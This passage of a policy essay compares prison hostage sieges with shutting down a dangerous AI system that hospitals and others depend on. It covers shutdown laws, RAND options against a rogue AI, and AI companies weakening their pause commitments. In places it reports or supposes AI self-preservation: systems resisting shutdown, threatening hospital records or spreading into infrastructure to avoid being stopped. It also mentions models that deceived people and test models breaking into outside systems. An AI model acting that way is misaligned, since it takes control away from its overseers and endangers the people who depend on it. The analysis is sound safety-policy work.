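| Lucasville, Ohio, 1993 | 11 days | Food, live broadcasts and a promise to review 21 grievances | 1 killed; the rest survived |
| Lewis, Arizona, 2004 | 15 days | Food, cigarettes, beer and a transfer out of the state's prisons | Both survived, one after a sexual assault |

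At Attica, more than 1,200 prisoners held a yard and about 40 hostages. The state's prison commissioner accepted 28 of their demands, mostly about conditions. The talks broke down largely over amnesty rather than release. Amnesty had become more important to the prisoners after an officer died of injuries from the first day's fighting. On 13 September Governor Nelson Rockefeller's administration sent in the state police, who dropped tear gas and fired into the yard for several minutes. They and other officers killed 29 prisoners and 10 hostages. Officials told reporters that prisoners had cut the hostages' throats, but autopsies showed that the hostages had died of gunshot wounds, and the prisoners had no guns.

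The rescuers at Attica killed about a quarter of the hostages in the yard. A rule against releasing prisoners does not determine what to do when talks stall, and officials there chose to attack after only four days.

The Huntsville siege came closest to a real test of the rule against opening the gate for hostages. Fred Gomez Carrasco, a drug trafficker serving a life sentence, and two other prisoners used smuggled pistols to seize about fifteen people in the prison library, most of them employees. They demanded a way out, and officials supplied an armoured car. On the eleventh day the three men started down a ramp towards it inside a shield built from blackboards and law books. Four hostages were inside with them, and others were tied around the outside. Officers tried to knock the shield over with fire hoses, and shooting broke out. The captors killed two women inside the shield. Carrasco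 shot himself, officers killed one of his partners, and the third was later executed.

The officials had pretended to open the gate so that they could draw the captors out of a strong position and attack them. The trick kept the three men in and most of the hostages alive, but it is hard to repeat. Captors who have heard of Huntsville have good reason to distrust an offer of a car, and may also distrust an honest promise that they can surrender safely.

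### Lucasville

Schwartz and Barry give a day-by-day account of the Ohio siege in *A Guide to Preparing for and Responding to Prison Emergencies* (2005). The siege began on Easter Sunday, after the warden told Muslim prisoners they would have to take a tuberculosis skin test that they objected to on religious grounds. Prisoners overpowered the officers in one corridor and took their keys, which opened every housing block along it. They also found the prison's manuals on negotiation and disturbance control, so they could read how the authorities planned to handle them.

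The building's design left some officers trapped inside. Each block had a stairwell at the back where an officer could lock himself in and telephone for help. The stairwell had another door to the yard, but block officers did not carry its key, because a prisoner who took it could have got out of the block. They relied on the prison's promise that colleagues would come and open the door, but the prison failed to organise the rescue. Two officers called five times in about an hour, and an armed team reached the outer door just as prisoners broke through the wall and captured the two officers.

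On the fourth day the prisoners hung out a sheet threatening to kill a hostage. Their demands included single cells, more education and more visits. A deputy spokeswoman, who had no training in handling the media during a crisis, told reporters that such threats had been common since the start and that there was no reason to take this one more seriously. The prisoners heard her on the news and soon afterwards killed Robert Vallandingham, an officer whom both staff and prisoners liked. According to Schwartz and Barry, most staff believed that the remark caused his death, though nobody can be sure. Publicly calling a threat empty gives captors a reason to carry it out, and officials can refuse a demand without saying that the captors are bluffing.

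That evening the prisoners released one hostage in return for a live radio broadcast, and the next day they released another for a television broadcast. The broadcasts were small concessions for two lives, but they came so soon after the killing that a later captor might conclude that killing works.

The warden came under heavy pressure to attack. Officers arriving for their shift saw Vallandingham's body in a corridor and begged the warden to storm the block. He refused because three groups of prisoners were holding the remaining hostages in separate places, and an assault would probably have killed those hostages. They walked out several days later. Nine prisoners had also died, all killed by other prisoners. The state later won 48 of the 50 cases it brought to court, so the captors were punished even though officials had promised to review their grievances.

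### Lewis

Two prisoners, Ricky Wassenaar and Steven Coy, began the Arizona siege with an escape attempt. Wassenaar, who was serving 26 years, told an officer in the prison kitchen that he had nothing to lose. He put on the officer's uniform, shaved off his beard and walked to the central watchtower before dawn, where another officer let him in. He took two officers captive there, and Coy, who was serving life, joined him. The rule on hostages did not deter them, though they may not have known about it.

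The rule on rank did not help in the first hour either, because staff can disregard a hostage's orders only if they know she is a hostage, and nobody outside knew there were any captives. Coy held a radio to the kitchen officer's mouth and made him report that all was well. In the tower, Wassenaar made a captive officer tell a colleague that the yard was not clear. The panel that investigated the siege, whose report Schwartz and Barry reprint, recommended a distress signal that would sound like routine radio talk.

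Wassenaar demanded a helicopter and a pizza. He dropped the helicopter demand within hours, and most of the later bargaining was over small things. A police robot delivered a handcuff key, and the prisoners sent the robot back with some shotgun ammunition. On the seventh day they released one officer in exchange for food. Negotiators traded blankets and cigarettes for medical checks on the other officer and proof that she was alive. The governor advised against airing an interview with Wassenaar live unless the prisoners first agreed to surrender and free her. The men surrendered on 1 February, after receiving steaks, beer and paperwork on their future custody.

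The transfer out of Arizona's prisons was the largest concession. The panel noted that prison systems commonly move hostage-takers anyway, partly to reduce their standing among other prisoners, so the state may have given up little. But a transfer is a real reward for a prisoner who badly wants to leave a particular prison system.

Arizona's written policy forbade any negotiation with hostage-takers, yet officials negotiated for all 15 days. The panel recommended dropping the policy because police could find no acceptable way to storm the tower. A ban on all bargaining is much harder to keep than a ban on opening the gate, because officials must refuse even a request for a sandwich when granting it might save a life. Each time they break the ban on bargaining, prisoners have more reason to doubt that the gate will stay shut. Massachusetts has a milder version of this problem, because its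 one-sentence policy forbids agreeing to any inmate demand.

Small concessions also prolong a siege, which usually favours the authorities, whereas a sailor at a watertight door has only seconds. The US Office of Justice Programs describes a three-day siege with eight hostages that ended through negotiation, exhaustion and desertions among the prisoners. Having time is probably the main reason the gate stayed shut at Lucasville and Lewis, where officials never had to choose between opening it and watching every hostage die.

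### Does refusing deter?

The evidence that these rules prevent hostage-taking is very weak. Large sieges are rare, and each is a case where deterrence failed. Nobody records when a prisoner considered taking hostages but did not, so the number of times deterrence worked is unknown. Many prison systems also have much the same rule, so there are few without it to compare them with.

The sieges suggest that captors believe the rule once they are surrounded. Wassenaar quickly dropped his demand for a helicopter, and the Lucasville prisoners bargained mainly over conditions. But the helicopter may only have been an opening demand, and riots are often poorly planned. The Lucasville prisoners later told investigators that they had never expected to capture a whole cell block, so they are unlikely to have thought about how a siege would end.

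How much deterrence would the rule need to justify itself? About one hostage in ten died at Huntsville, Lucasville and Lewis taken together. Suppose, then, that a siege with ten hostages costs one life on average if the gate stays shut. Suppose that opening it would cut this to 0.4, but that the escaped captors would kill an average of 0.2 people outside. Opening then saves 0.4 lives in each siege. If d is the share of sieges that a firm rule prevents, the rule breaks even when

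(1 − d) × 1 = 0.6

so it has to prevent at least 40% of them. Apart from the death rate with the gate shut, these figures are invented. If escaped captors would kill 0.6 people or more, keeping the gate shut is right without any deterrence at all.

In a 2016 study of terrorist kidnappings, Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period from 1978, the increase was 26% to 57%. If refusing every demand had prevented all of those extra kidnappings, it would have reduced the total by 39% to 47% in the recent period and by 21% to 36% in the longer one. Reductions of that size would put a prison rule slightly above or below break-even on the invented figures.

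In a 2017 study for the think tank New America, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped, but they did find a large difference in what happened to the hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their European captives but only 25% of the Americans, whose government refuses concessions. Some of that gap may reflect which groups held the hostages and how much those groups hated the United States.

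These findings apply only partly to prisons. Kidnappers hide their captives and usually want money, while prisoners are already surrounded and would need someone to open a gate. Kidnapping groups also take hostages repeatedly and learn who pays, but a prisoner may do it once, in a panic. These differences make a prisoner less likely to consider an authority's record. But a prison's refusal is easier to believe, because a prison cannot secretly release a captor during a televised siege. A family or an employer can pay a ransom in secret, which undermines a government's promise that nobody will pay.

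## Shutting down an AI system that people depend on

Officials at Lucasville and Lewis could negotiate for days because the prisoners stayed behind the wall. A dangerous AI system might copy itself elsewhere in far less time, or someone might copy it. Its operator's strongest response is a *full shutdown*, which means stopping every copy the operator controls, in training and in use. The people who would lose most from a shutdown are usually far from the computers. They may be patients in a hospital whose software relies on the system, and many of them won't know that it does.

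### Who is inside

Users, and the people served by anything built on the system, are the largest group of insiders. Like the residents of West Point, most of them never agreed to bear the burden of containment. But a shutdown takes a service away from them rather than trapping them with the hazard, as a cordon does, and someone can arrange a substitute in advance. They are also mostly statistical lives, since nobody can know beforehand which patient will die because a hospital lost its software.

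Users can still put strong pressure on whoever can shut a system down. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to, with a newer one in ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days and did not withdraw it from ChatGPT until February 2026. This was not an emergency shutdown, and users had the newer model throughout.

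Some of the people inside would be closer to hostages. A criminal running AI agents inside a hospital's network might threaten to wipe its records if the developer cut the agents off, and an AI system acting on its own might in principle do the same. A known policy of shutting down anyway could discourage a person from making the threat, as prison rules against opening the gate for hostages could discourage prisoners from taking them. It would discourage an AI system only if the system took people's likely response into account. Gruetzemacher's (2026) framework for handling AI that has escaped human control cites research in which systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown. That research is a reason to plan for threats, but it doesn't show that the policy would deter them.

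Staff at a data centre are in a much better position than the technicians in NASA's lunar laboratory. They cannot carry an AI system out in their bodies, so they can leave before or after someone cuts the power, and locking them in would protect almost nobody. Guards might have to search them for storage devices, and a few people might have to stay to confirm that the machines are off.

On some views, the AI system is itself an insider. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system has experiences or interests, and nobody has a reliable test. If a system does have them, shutting it down might harm it. But shutdown is closer to suspending the system than to killing it if someone keeps its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the system could be run again. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models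 for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not promise to act on those preferences. One reason it gave was the possible welfare of models. Another was safety, because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Storing the weights costs little and removes one objection to stopping a system quickly, but it also preserves the hazard, so someone has to guard them.

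### Copies outside the barrier

A sailor who shuts a watertight door can see whether it holds, but an AI company that stops all its own copies of a system may not know whether another copy is running elsewhere. If someone has stolen the weights, or the company has published them, the people who depend on the company's service suffer all the harm of losing it while the danger continues.

How much a shutdown achieves therefore depends on how far copies of the model have already spread. If the weights are secure and the danger comes from what the model does on the company's own computers, the company can probably contain it. If thousands of people have downloaded the model, the company can do almost nothing. Between these extremes, the largest models are easier to contain because they need racks of specialised chips, and relatively few organisations own enough of them. Companies that rent out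 those chips can stop copies that the developer cannot reach, if they know what their customers are running.

### What sudden loss does

More than a billion people now use AI. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. In a US government survey, 71% of American hospitals were using predictive AI built into their patient records in 2024. Dependence is probably much lower than use, because most users could go back to what they did before. That will get harder as staff stop practising the work that AI takes over. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies as organisations build AI agents into economic, technical and social systems.

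Ordinary software failures give an idea of the harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Delta cancelled about 7,000 over five days because its software for assigning crews could not catch up. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Likewise, if an operator shuts down an AI system on a false alarm, the disruption may continue after the system is switched back on.

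In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues scanned the networks of 2,232 American hospitals from outside and detected disruption at 759 of them during the CrowdStrike failure. At least 239 of the affected services dealt directly with patient care. The scans could not show whether any patient came to harm, and CrowdStrike disputed the findings.

Evidence about deaths comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay studied hospital patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. Normally about 3 in 100 of these patients die in hospital, but about 4 in 100 died among those already there when an attack began. The economists estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. An attack usually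 disables many systems at once, so losing a single AI service should do less damage, unless the hospital relies on it for most of its work.

In February 2024, UnitedHealth deliberately shut down a system that much of American health care depended on. Criminals had broken into its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which handles insurance claims and prescriptions, and UnitedHealth cut the connections to Change's data centres to keep the malicious software from spreading. Pharmacies struggled to process prescriptions and hospitals went unpaid. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported effects on patient care. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, who had an obvious interest in defending the decision, told Congress that the shutdown was extremely disruptive but right, and that it had kept the attack from spreading beyond Change. The company also lent billions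 of dollars to hospitals and doctors without interest, so it bore part of the loss. The case shows that a company will shut down an essential service when it can see an intruder and fears for the rest of its own business.

Operators may not know who depends on them. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud computing service in northern Virginia disrupted payment apps, British banks and many other services for about 15 hours. Few of the people in Britain who could not reach their accounts would have known that their bank relied on computers in Virginia. Similarly, an AI developer that sells to software firms, which then sell to hospitals, may have little idea which wards use its model.

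### California's shutdown clause

The best-known attempt to write a shutdown rule for AI is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", meaning the ability to stop the training, the model and all derivatives of it that the developer controlled.

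The next clause concerned people who would depend on the model. A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to "take into account, as appropriate, the risk" that stopping the model or particular derivatives "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". The bill defined critical infrastructure as anything whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

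This is a loose escape clause. A developer could sensibly use it to justify warning hospitals first, or leaving a hospital's version running for a few hours while staff switched to paper. But if the weights themselves are dangerous, the hospital's version may be as dangerous as the rest. Any widely used model will also have some customers in critical infrastructure, so a developer reluctant to shut it down could nearly always cite the clause. Schelling's point about visible loopholes also applies, because a criminal who wanted to keep a model running, or a system capable of planning to avoid shutdown, would have a reason to get the model into hospitals and power companies.

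The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, and left them to describe in detail the conditions for doing so. A developer had to follow its own written protocol, which made the conditions a precommitment of sorts, but it could change the protocol if it published the change within 30 days. A separate clause barred developers from offering a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Cloud companies had to be able to shut down any computing resources that a customer was using to train or run models. Unlike developers, they had no duty to consider infrastructure, although they would probably know even less about who depended on the model.

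Opponents also worried about sudden loss of access. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren warned that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that businesses might abruptly lose access if the state's attorney general ordered a shutdown, and that hackers could exploit the switch. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition said that customers might leave American cloud providers.

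Lofgren's objection applies the entry problem to businesses instead of nurses. It is weak for models that people use over the internet. Their developers can already cut customers off and regularly retire old models, yet businesses still build on them. The objection would be stronger for models that anyone can download, but the duty in the final bill applied only to copies the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that an earlier draft went further. That draft also listed full shutdown among the orders a court could make, while the final text mentioned only injunctions in general.

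The danger from hackers is more serious. A switch that stops a model in every hospital at once would let an attacker cause all the harm of a shutdown when there was no hazard to contain. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would reduce that risk but would also cause some delay.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Gavin Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. The message does not mention shutdown.

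### The laws that followed

The next attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) lists this reporting system among the law's main achievements. The law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The 15-day limit is longer than the siege at Lucasville lasted, although the 24-hour rule should cover the most urgent cases.

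The EU's AI Act requires a stop function, but only for particular uses of AI. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online guide to that part of the Act, says developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Under the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

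Because of those last words, the EU rule obliges the designer to deal with part of the problem beforehand. In that respect it is better than the clause in California's SB 1047, which called for a developer to consider disruption during the emergency, when there might be no time to do anything about it. But a safe halt does not keep the service going. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency can stop without corrupting any records and still leave a crowded waiting room with nobody trained to do the ranking. Another article of the Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require them in every case.

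The rule does not yet apply to most of the systems it will cover. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for these systems. The Act's separate rules on general-purpose models let the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

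| Law | Who may stop the system | Who bears most of the loss | Provision for people who depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, a cloud company or a court | Users and the people they serve | Developers had to consider disruption to infrastructure |
| SB 53 | Nobody gains a new power to do so | Not addressed | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The person overseeing the system | The organisation using it and the people it serves | The system must be able to halt safely |
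| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can require withdrawal | Users across the EU | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |

None of these laws requires a shutdown to go ahead whatever happens to the people who depend on the system, so none contains a no-rescue rule. They also leave those people to bear any losses the shutdown causes. UnitedHealth lent money to the hospitals it had cut off, but these laws would not require an AI developer to do the same.

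### Last resorts against a system that has spread

No company can use its own switch to stop an AI system that has spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and without other countries' consent. Vermeer considered only extreme cases, in which a system was an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government.

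| Measure | Intended effect | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, producing electromagnetic pulses | Destroy the computers or power supply that the system needs | Loss of electricity and communications; possible nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the internet | Stop the system from spreading and coordinating its copies | Disruption to finance, public safety, traffic control and industry |
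| Specialised AI programs | Use up the computing power the system needs, or delete it | Unintended damage; the programs might themselves escape control |

The pulses would do the most harm. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 explosions. Even then the computers might survive, because ordinary building materials weaken a pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more vulnerable, so the attack might cut off electricity to millions of people and leave the AI system running on protected machines. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that using pulses may not be viable, and that cutting power to a known data centre or region would be better where possible.

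Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but hard. Networks have many owners and many routes, including more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's domain name system have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to disable that system with some help from allies. People would lose access to websites and services over the next day or so, but a capable AI system could keep using numerical addresses. Vermeer writes that an internet shutdown would at best contain the AI system, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

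The programs designed to fight a rogue system are still speculative. Any that worked by using up computing power would presumably also slow the machines hospitals and banks rely on.

All three measures would impose losses on people in other countries, who would have no say in the decision. The passengers on the Diamond Princess at least had governments negotiating for them. Vermeer proposes no rule for when to act, but does require that the pulses weaken the system more than they weaken people's ability to survive and keep fighting it.

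### Emergency plans for loss of control

Most planners concentrate on the earlier stages, when a shutdown could still work. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND study, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

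A no-rescue rule needs a threshold to trigger it. A sailor knows that the order to shut the door applies when water is coming in, but an engineer who sees a model copy files it should not have touched may not know whether this is the start of a catastrophe or an ordinary bug. According to *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), loss of control would probably develop gradually, without the sudden alarm familiar from films. That would leave more time to investigate, but people might keep postponing the shutdown of a system that hospitals were using.

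Officials might also spend the first days not knowing that AI was involved. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Participants wanted more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before such a crisis. This is weak evidence that a plan would work, but it suggests that people who have to improvise soon notice what is missing.

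China has gone further than most countries in planning for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a danger, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy journal. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the country's emergency system, in use since the early 2000s, could be extended to cover loss of control of AI and its use in making weapons. A state with an established chain of command can more easily decide who may order a shutdown. But a chain of command does not ensure that anyone will protect the people who depend on the system, just as it did not protect the residents of West Point during the Ebola quarantine.

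The United States has no such chain for AI. California, New York and the EU require companies to report incidents, but "reporting is not response", as the think tank The Future Society puts it, and no federal plan sets out what to do when a system becomes too dangerous. The US government might also need other governments to act at the same time. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests drafting agreements in advance for use in a crisis. Governments could use them to settle who may request a shutdown abroad and who compensates the people affected, since both would be very hard to negotiate within hours.

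Gruetzemacher divides the work into response, which covers containing and neutralising the system, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions beforehand. Resilience largely determines how much harm a shutdown does, and so how sure officials must be before they order one.

### What a tested fallback changes

Suppose officials suspect that an AI system is dangerous and would need to shut it down for ten days to find out and repair it. Hospitals rely on the system, and 20 more people die each day it is off. That number is invented, but 2,000 or more people die in American hospitals on an ordinary day, so 20 more would raise the total by at most 1%. The system is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous, it will kill a million people unless it is stopped, and a shutdown has only a 50% chance of stopping it because there may be copies elsewhere.

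The shutdown costs 10 × 20 = 200 lives and saves an average of p × 0.5 × 1,000,000. Stopping the system is therefore right if

p > 200 / 500,000 = 0.0004

or 4 in 10,000. This is the earlier threshold for opening a barrier, applied to the decision to close one.

Suppose the hospitals have a fallback, such as simpler software and staff who have practised using it, which cuts the loss to 2 lives a day. The shutdown then causes 20 deaths, and the threshold falls to 4 in 100,000. If officials put the danger at 1 in 10,000, stopping the system saves 50 lives on average, so they should stop it. Without the fallback they should leave it running, because the shutdown would cause 200 deaths.

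| Situation | Lives lost in a ten-day shutdown | Stopping is right if the danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 200 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Untested fallback with a 60% chance of working | 92 on average | About 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Tested fallback that works | 20 | 4 in 100,000 |
| Tested fallback, but a shutdown has only a 5% chance of stopping the danger | 20 | 4 in 10,000 |

An untested fallback may not be good enough. If it has a 60% chance of working, a shutdown would kill an average of 92 people, and at a danger of 1 in 10,000 officials should still leave the system running. Stopping it becomes the better choice only if they are at least 83% sure the fallback will work. If so many copies of the system exist elsewhere that a shutdown has only a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe, the danger needed to justify one rises back to what it was without any fallback. Securing the weights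 and preparing the hospitals therefore both make a shutdown worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion.

The example assumes that every day of the shutdown is equally harmful, which is unlikely. Hospitals may manage on paper for a day and then struggle as work piles up, or they may do worst in the first hours and then improve. If one day is long enough for a decisive test, officials should try a one-day stop first. They cannot estimate p to within a few parts in 100,000, and neither could NASA's doctors. But a fallback helps even when the estimate is rough, because it makes stopping by mistake less harmful.

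Testing the fallback by running hospitals on it alone for one day a year would also lose 2 lives a year, on the same figures. At a danger of 1 in 10,000, a shutdown with a working fallback would lose 20 lives and save 50 on average, a net gain of 30 each time a suspicion arises. The annual test therefore saves more lives than it loses if such a suspicion arises more often than about once in 15 years. Hospitals could reduce the loss of life by testing one ward at a time with the AI system on standby.

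A hospital may decline to pay for any of this, which can be reasonable from its own point of view, because the fallback mainly protects the public by making it easier for someone else to order a shutdown. If the hospital expects that nobody will dare to switch off a system that so many patients depend on, it has even less reason to prepare. Each hospital that reasons this way makes a shutdown more harmful and therefore less likely, much as each new house on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain makes it harder for the government to refuse to build levees. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the drill as a condition of using the system.

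## AI companies' promises to stop

No operator is known to have shut down an AI system when doing so would greatly harm people, so it is unknown whether one would. The nearest evidence is how AI companies have treated their promises to pause training or withhold a model if they could not make it safe. A company that keeps such a promise mainly loses money and ground to competitors, and few lives depend on whether a new model arrives six weeks late. The company bears most of that loss itself, whereas a shutdown would mostly hurt patients and other users. A company might therefore break a promise to pause but still shut down a system that was visibly killing people, or keep its promise but abandon a shutdown when hospitals began to call.

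### What the companies promised

Anthropic made the first of these promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy paired dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, with safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The original text required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

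OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI would release only models rated "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those rated "high" or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in May 2024. If a model neared a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or take other precautions instead.

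That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies jointly promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases where they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. The companies were to define the thresholds by early 2025, in consultation with governments and others. More companies have signed since. But because each company sets its own thresholds, it can keep the Seoul promise by raising them. Under all these promises, the company itself also judges whether a model has reached the limit.

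### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, which makes its promise the easiest to follow.

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; the threshold for automated AI research split in two | More detailed |
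| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Public goals and regular risk reports in place of the commitment to pause | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of the threshold for automated AI research | Little change, according to Anthropic |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee the company may request outside review of risk reports | Stricter |
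| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Meant to track the danger better |

Anthropic doubled its testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late. It said the delay had produced better tests and that rushed ones would be worse. This is a reasonable explanation for a three-day delay but a weak reason to double the interval.

The May 2025 change is more troubling because Anthropic made part of the policy easier to meet just before it first applied ASL-3 safeguards that month. The change narrowed the list of thieves the company had to keep out. The earlier text had left off only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. The policy still made Anthropic put the remaining safeguards in place, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company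 later said the cost had been reasonable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) removed the promise to pause. The old policy set the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed Anthropic to pausing if it fell short, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research group GovAI. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list that it recommends to the whole industry. In it, Anthropic describes its published safety goals as "nonbinding".

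Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and stronger models had been released before the trials ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

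Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold of being able to fully automate entry-level AI research, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause, because the policy called for a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic was already writing similar reports. A pause was more likely at the higher levels, and Anthropic said openly that it was rewriting the policy before reaching them.

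Those levels may now be near. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Under version 3.1, the threshold was a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further revision of that threshold, so METR's figure may be further from the current limit than it looks. The current policy is version 3.4, in force since July. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by the eve of its stock market debut in November.

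### Clauses about rivals

A year earlier, the other two companies had made their promises depend on what competitors did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to check beforehand that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and to disclose the change publicly.

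Both companies also tightened other parts of their policies. OpenAI's 2025 version required safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model that reached the "Critical" level. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version added thresholds for harmful manipulation and covered some large-scale use of models inside the company.

A promise to stop has a loose exception if it lets the company continue when a competitor releases a model without comparable safeguards. The company itself decides whether the safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing them. If every company's promise has this exception, one company's careless release can free all the others from their promises.

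OpenAI was the first of the three to announce that a model had crossed its highest threshold. In July 2026, unreleased models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI reported in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it had seen early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. By 1 September it was sure, and it wrote in *Path to Astra* that the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

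OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards at that point, and the company added them before releasing Astra. This met the promise as written. But OpenAI also decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and it had begun rewriting the framework while Astra was approaching the threshold, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rewrite after a serious accident may well be an improvement, but the company was changing the rule just as it became important.

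### Did Anthropic drop its promise because it was about to bind?

Critics argue that the promise was easy to keep in 2023, when no model was near the higher levels, and that Anthropic dropped it as models approached them. In a reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that Anthropic's staff had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and called the change to a conditional policy "massive".

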